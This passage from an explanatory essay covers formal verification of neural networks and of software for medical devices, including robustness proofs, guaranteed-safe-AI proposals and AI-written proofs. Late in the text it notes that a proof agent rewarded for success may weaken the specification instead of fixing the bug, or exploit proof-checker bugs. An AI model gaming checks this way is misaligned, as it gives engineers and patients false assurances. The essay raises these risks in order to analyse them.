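The network labels the image "suspicious" if the score h₁ − h₂ is above zero. For x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3, the score is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the label is "suspicious". If each input can vary by ε = 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4, which puts h₁ between 0.6 and 1.2 and h₂ between 0.3 and 0.7. Judging by these ranges alone, the score could be as low as 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, so they do not prove that the label is stable.

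But that lowest score can't occur, because it combines the minimum of h₁, where x₁ is 0.5, with the maximum of h₂, where x₁ is 0.7. A better verifier carries formulas as well as ranges through the layers. Both neurons stay positive here, so the score equals x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.4, which is never less than 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.1. The label is therefore the same for every input in the range. With ε = 0.2, the inputs x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.5 are a counterexample, with a score of −0.2.

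Larger networks are harder to verify because many neurons can be positive for some inputs in the range and zero for others. The verifier can enclose each such neuron between two straight lines, which makes the bounds looser, or treat the two cases separately. Splitting thirty such neurons can produce over a billion cases. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2025 verification contest, starts with the lines and splits cases where the resulting bounds are too loose for a proof.

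### How large a network?

In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the contest's 25 sets of problems, which vary in size.

| Network | Parameters | Input values |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
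| VGG-16, a well-known image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 |

The table gives the sizes of the problems, and a tool scores nothing on a problem if it runs out of time. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only a single pixel to change. A digital mammogram has several million pixels, many more than any image in the table.

Researchers gave up accuracy to make it feasible to verify the transformers, a type of network with a more complicated structure. The team that proposed them cut the number of layers to two or three, and the networks label only 60% and 62% of unaltered images correctly. Verifiers also make mistakes, and the contest deducts 150 points for a wrong answer, compared with the 10 it awards for a correct one. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) addresses such mistakes by verifying the certifier itself, which leaves users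 less to take on trust.

Two other methods can handle larger networks. One is to build the network so that its output cannot change faster than a known rate. If the score can change by at most 2 for each unit of change in the input, and it is 0.4 above the threshold, no input change smaller than 0.2 can flip the label. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a 2026 method that extends this approach to networks with a billion parameters. As the paper's title indicates, networks that differ only in their seed, which sets the random starting point of training, can differ greatly in how much robustness anyone can certify. A manufacturer that retrains its network would therefore have to certify it again.

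The other method, randomized smoothing, treats the network as a black box. The device adds random noise to many copies of the image, has the network label each copy, and reports the majority label. If 90% of the copies get the same label and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, that label holds for any change to the image with a total size (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) of up to 0.32. Spread evenly over a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, this is about a third of one brightness level per pixel. The guarantee is statistical because the device estimates the 90% from a sample.

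Both kinds of work have reached medical imaging. *NNV3* (2026) extends a verifier to networks that read three-dimensional scans. It represents every permitted variation of a scan as one geometric set and computes how each layer transforms that set. *CalCErt* (2026) addresses a gap in ordinary robustness, which protects the label but not the confidence the network reports with it. A small change to a scan could leave the label as "malignant" while the confidence fell from 95% to 55%, and a doctor might then skip a biopsy. *CalCErt* certifies calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, for groups of cases with similar confidence. It describes this as a first step on a problem that nobody had explored in medical imaging.

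### A wrong diagnosis can be perfectly robust

If the two patches in the toy example came from a healthy patient, the label "suspicious" is a false alarm, and the proof shows that the network gives the same false alarm for every change up to 0.1. A network that labels every image "no tumour" is robust at every image for every ε, but it misses every tumour.

Too much robustness can force an error. If an early tumour is so faint that it changes no pixel by more than ε, a network that is robust within ε of the healthy image must give the same label to the image with the tumour, so one of the two labels is wrong. Choosing ε is therefore a clinical decision, because it determines which differences cannot change the network's label.

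A robustness proof also covers only images close to x, and a new patient's scan will differ from every image in the test set by far more than one brightness level. A device could compute a certificate for each new scan, but the certificate would show only that small changes to the scan would not change the label. Measuring how often the label is right requires a trial on patients like those the device will see.

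Proof is more useful when a network controls something, because people can then specify what it must never do. One set of problems in the 2025 contest, from the aerospace company Collins, uses networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part. The properties include monotonicity, which requires the estimate to move in the expected direction as the sensor readings change. An engineer could similarly require that a higher glucose reading never makes an insulin network propose a smaller dose if the other inputs stay the same. The proofs in GlucOS cover the small program that limits the network's doses, not the network itself.

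### A proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Some AI researchers want proofs about what an AI system does to the world, which would require much more than proving robustness. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes giving such systems a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes the system's surroundings and every effect the system might have on them that matters for safety. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model, or gives a sound upper bound on the probability that it does not.

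The world model holds what Zave and Jackson called the domain assumptions (K), and the safety specification is what they called the requirement (R). *Glycemic Safety Tube* already has this form on a small scale. Its world model is a set of equations for glucose and insulin, its specification is a glucose range, and its verifier is a mathematical proof.

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs work on symbols, and nobody can represent the relevant parts of the world in symbols accurately enough. In one of his main examples, the human body, he argues that proving a new DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a whole body for years. In 2022 the leading simulation of this kind covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need detailed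 data about the body at the start. In 2024 Google researchers published a map of about a millionth of a human brain, which took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes).

Dickson adds that even if the proof is right, the user has to know that the machine in the room is the one the proof describes. The Impella consoles with the wrong capacitors would have failed that check. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a critic makes the biological point more strongly, arguing that modelling of this kind would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

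One commenter on Dickson's essay replies that he attacked a stronger claim than the proposal's supporters had made. They had suggested narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. This is a property of the machine, so proving it doesn't require simulating a body. The equivalent for a pump is a proof that it never delivers more than 2 mg per hour. But someone must still establish that 2 mg per hour is safe, just as someone must decide which pathogens to list.

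Another reply is that if a system is safe, a proof of its safety exists. It relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. But the theorem covers only what follows from the axioms, and the dispute is about whether any axioms we can write are true of patients.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, a proponent proposes making it illegal to release the most capable AI without quantitative safety bounds, and compares this to the rules for selling drugs. The comparison partly supports Dickson. Drug companies get their safety figures from trials on people because they cannot calculate them from a model of the body. Drug regulators do without a proof, and the bounds the speaker wants could in principle also come from trials.

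Dickson's argument is strongest where the specification concerns harm itself, and weaker where a very loose model is enough. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the world model need not be complete and should include too much rather than too little. The random heart model does this, and the pacemaker's rate limits still hold because they concern the timing of the pacemaker's own pulses. But if an insulin model allowed glucose to do anything at any moment, no controller could keep it in range, so the model has to include assumptions about real bodies, which can be false.

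The proponents also expected AI to help with the mathematics. Dickson agreed that it would probably help prove theorems, but thought that only a superintelligence could help model the world, if AI could help with that at all. Since then, AI has made great progress in proving theorems.

### A theorem from every crash test

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, announced that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the proofs cover the compiled code, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests programs by fuzzing, which means running them on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes.

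The method turns existing tests into specifications. A fuzz test passes if the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude had to prove that each test would pass for every input. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), it did this in a few weeks for 239 test programs and all inputs under 64 MB. There are more than 2<sup>500,000,000</sup> such inputs, so fuzzing could never cover them all.

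The proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs, which run to about 180 million lines according to OpenNET (2026), a Russian software news site. A person reading one line per second without a break would need nearly six years to read them, which supports De Millo and colleagues' prediction that nobody would read such proofs. Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text.

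The theorems apply only to a model of a RISC-V processor, a model of how Linux behaves and a fixed amount of memory. They treat each program as a single thread, with no other task running alongside it. A proof of this kind might well have caught the Ivenix fault in which typing 0010 could freeze the screen. It would not have covered the Therac-25's fault at Tyler or the Ivenix fault that occurred when one infusion started as another ended, because both depend on the order of separate events. It would also not catch a program that calculates ten times the right dose, because that program still exits normally.

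*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete program, including its standard library, running on x86, the processor family in most PCs. The team used AI models guided by human experts. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove the memory safety of parts of a decompression library. The agents ran 1,595 sessions on one routine, while people controlled the specifications. The work exposed a case where the C language does not define the program's behavior.

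None of these projects involved a medical device, but they show that the labour needed for proof, which has kept most device companies from using it, is falling fast.

Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* why an unreliable AI model can still write proofs. If the model invents a false step, the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. Kleppmann calls it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past the checker. That is a little too confident after the Lean bugs of summer 2026. An agent that makes thousands of attempts and whose only goal is success is more likely than an engineer to stumble on a bug in the checker.

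### Who writes the specification?

Many verification engineers now argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty will shift to specifications. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make this case in detail in *The proof is in the spec*. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells the expertise they say is scarce, but their evidence comes mostly from other teams.

The SysMoBench project asked Claude to write a formal model of Etcd, an existing program that keeps data consistent across several computers using a published method called Raft. Claude produced essentially the model printed in the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across the leading AI models, the formal models scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the real program. The generic infusion pump and GlucOS both relied on hand translations between a program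 and its formal version. An AI model could produce such a translation in minutes, but given these scores, a manufacturer should compare the translation with the real software on many inputs before relying on any proof about it.

AI models also misstate what people want proved. One test gave an AI tool a deliberately false step: if 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The tool wrote the statement in Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, so the condition is never true and the false statement becomes provable. A similar mistake in a medical program would be easy to miss. If an AI agent wrote a contract for a dose calculator and declared the drug's concentration to be a whole number of milligrams per millilitre, the proof might succeed, but it would not apply to the bag in Edmonton, which held 45.57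 mg/mL.

In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an agent got 89.5% of graduate-level mathematical statements to compile in Lean but translated only 60.5% faithfully. For Rust programs, AI-written specifications left out assumptions about inputs, accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones. AI models reviewing these specifications missed a quarter of the failures, so a second model is no substitute for a human reader. An agent rewarded for successful proofs also has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug.

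But not every specification needs an expert to write it from nothing. Several recent projects took theirs from something that already existed.

| Project | Source of the specification |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and Theorem, 123 libraries | Existing fuzz tests |
| Anthropic, the Linux kernel's version of zlib | The published standard for the format |
| Microsoft, SymCrypt cryptography library | Published cryptography standards |
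| Theorem, translation between proof languages | The original text |

People still have to check that the formal version matches the source. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes human effort as going mainly into reviewing the formalised standards. With *lf-lean*, Theorem aims to keep this work from growing by having people review one generator that produces the specifications for a whole type of task, instead of a specification for every program. Theorem reports a 350-fold speed-up over manual verification. The approach suits translation because "correct" always means that the new version matches the old.

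Device manufacturers could use the same idea for updates, by proving that a new version behaves exactly like the old one except where the engineers meant to change it. Attempting such a proof could have exposed the false battery reading that an Ivenix repair introduced, if the old version calculated battery health correctly. The new version would also keep every old bug outside the intended change. That might be safer for a while in Trio, the insulin system whose users had adapted their settings to its bugs.

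Specifications are also easier to test when proofs take little effort to write. An AI agent could write a deliberately faulty routine, like the one that always sets the T34 syringe driver to 5 mL per hour, and prove that it meets the contract, which would show the engineer that the contract is too weak. It could also check that a contract's conditions can be met, which would expose the mistake about 3<sup>x</sup> = 5. Before 2026 few teams could spare the effort to prove things about programs they knew to be wrong.

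The claim that the difficulty moves to the specification is right for medical devices, except that the difficulty was always there. When the FDA asks for a pump's interruptions at low flow to be "minimal", no published standard or older program gives a number. An AI model could propose a limit of two seconds, or twenty, and prove within an hour that the pump meets it, but someone who knows how quickly the drug wears off would still have to decide which limit is right.
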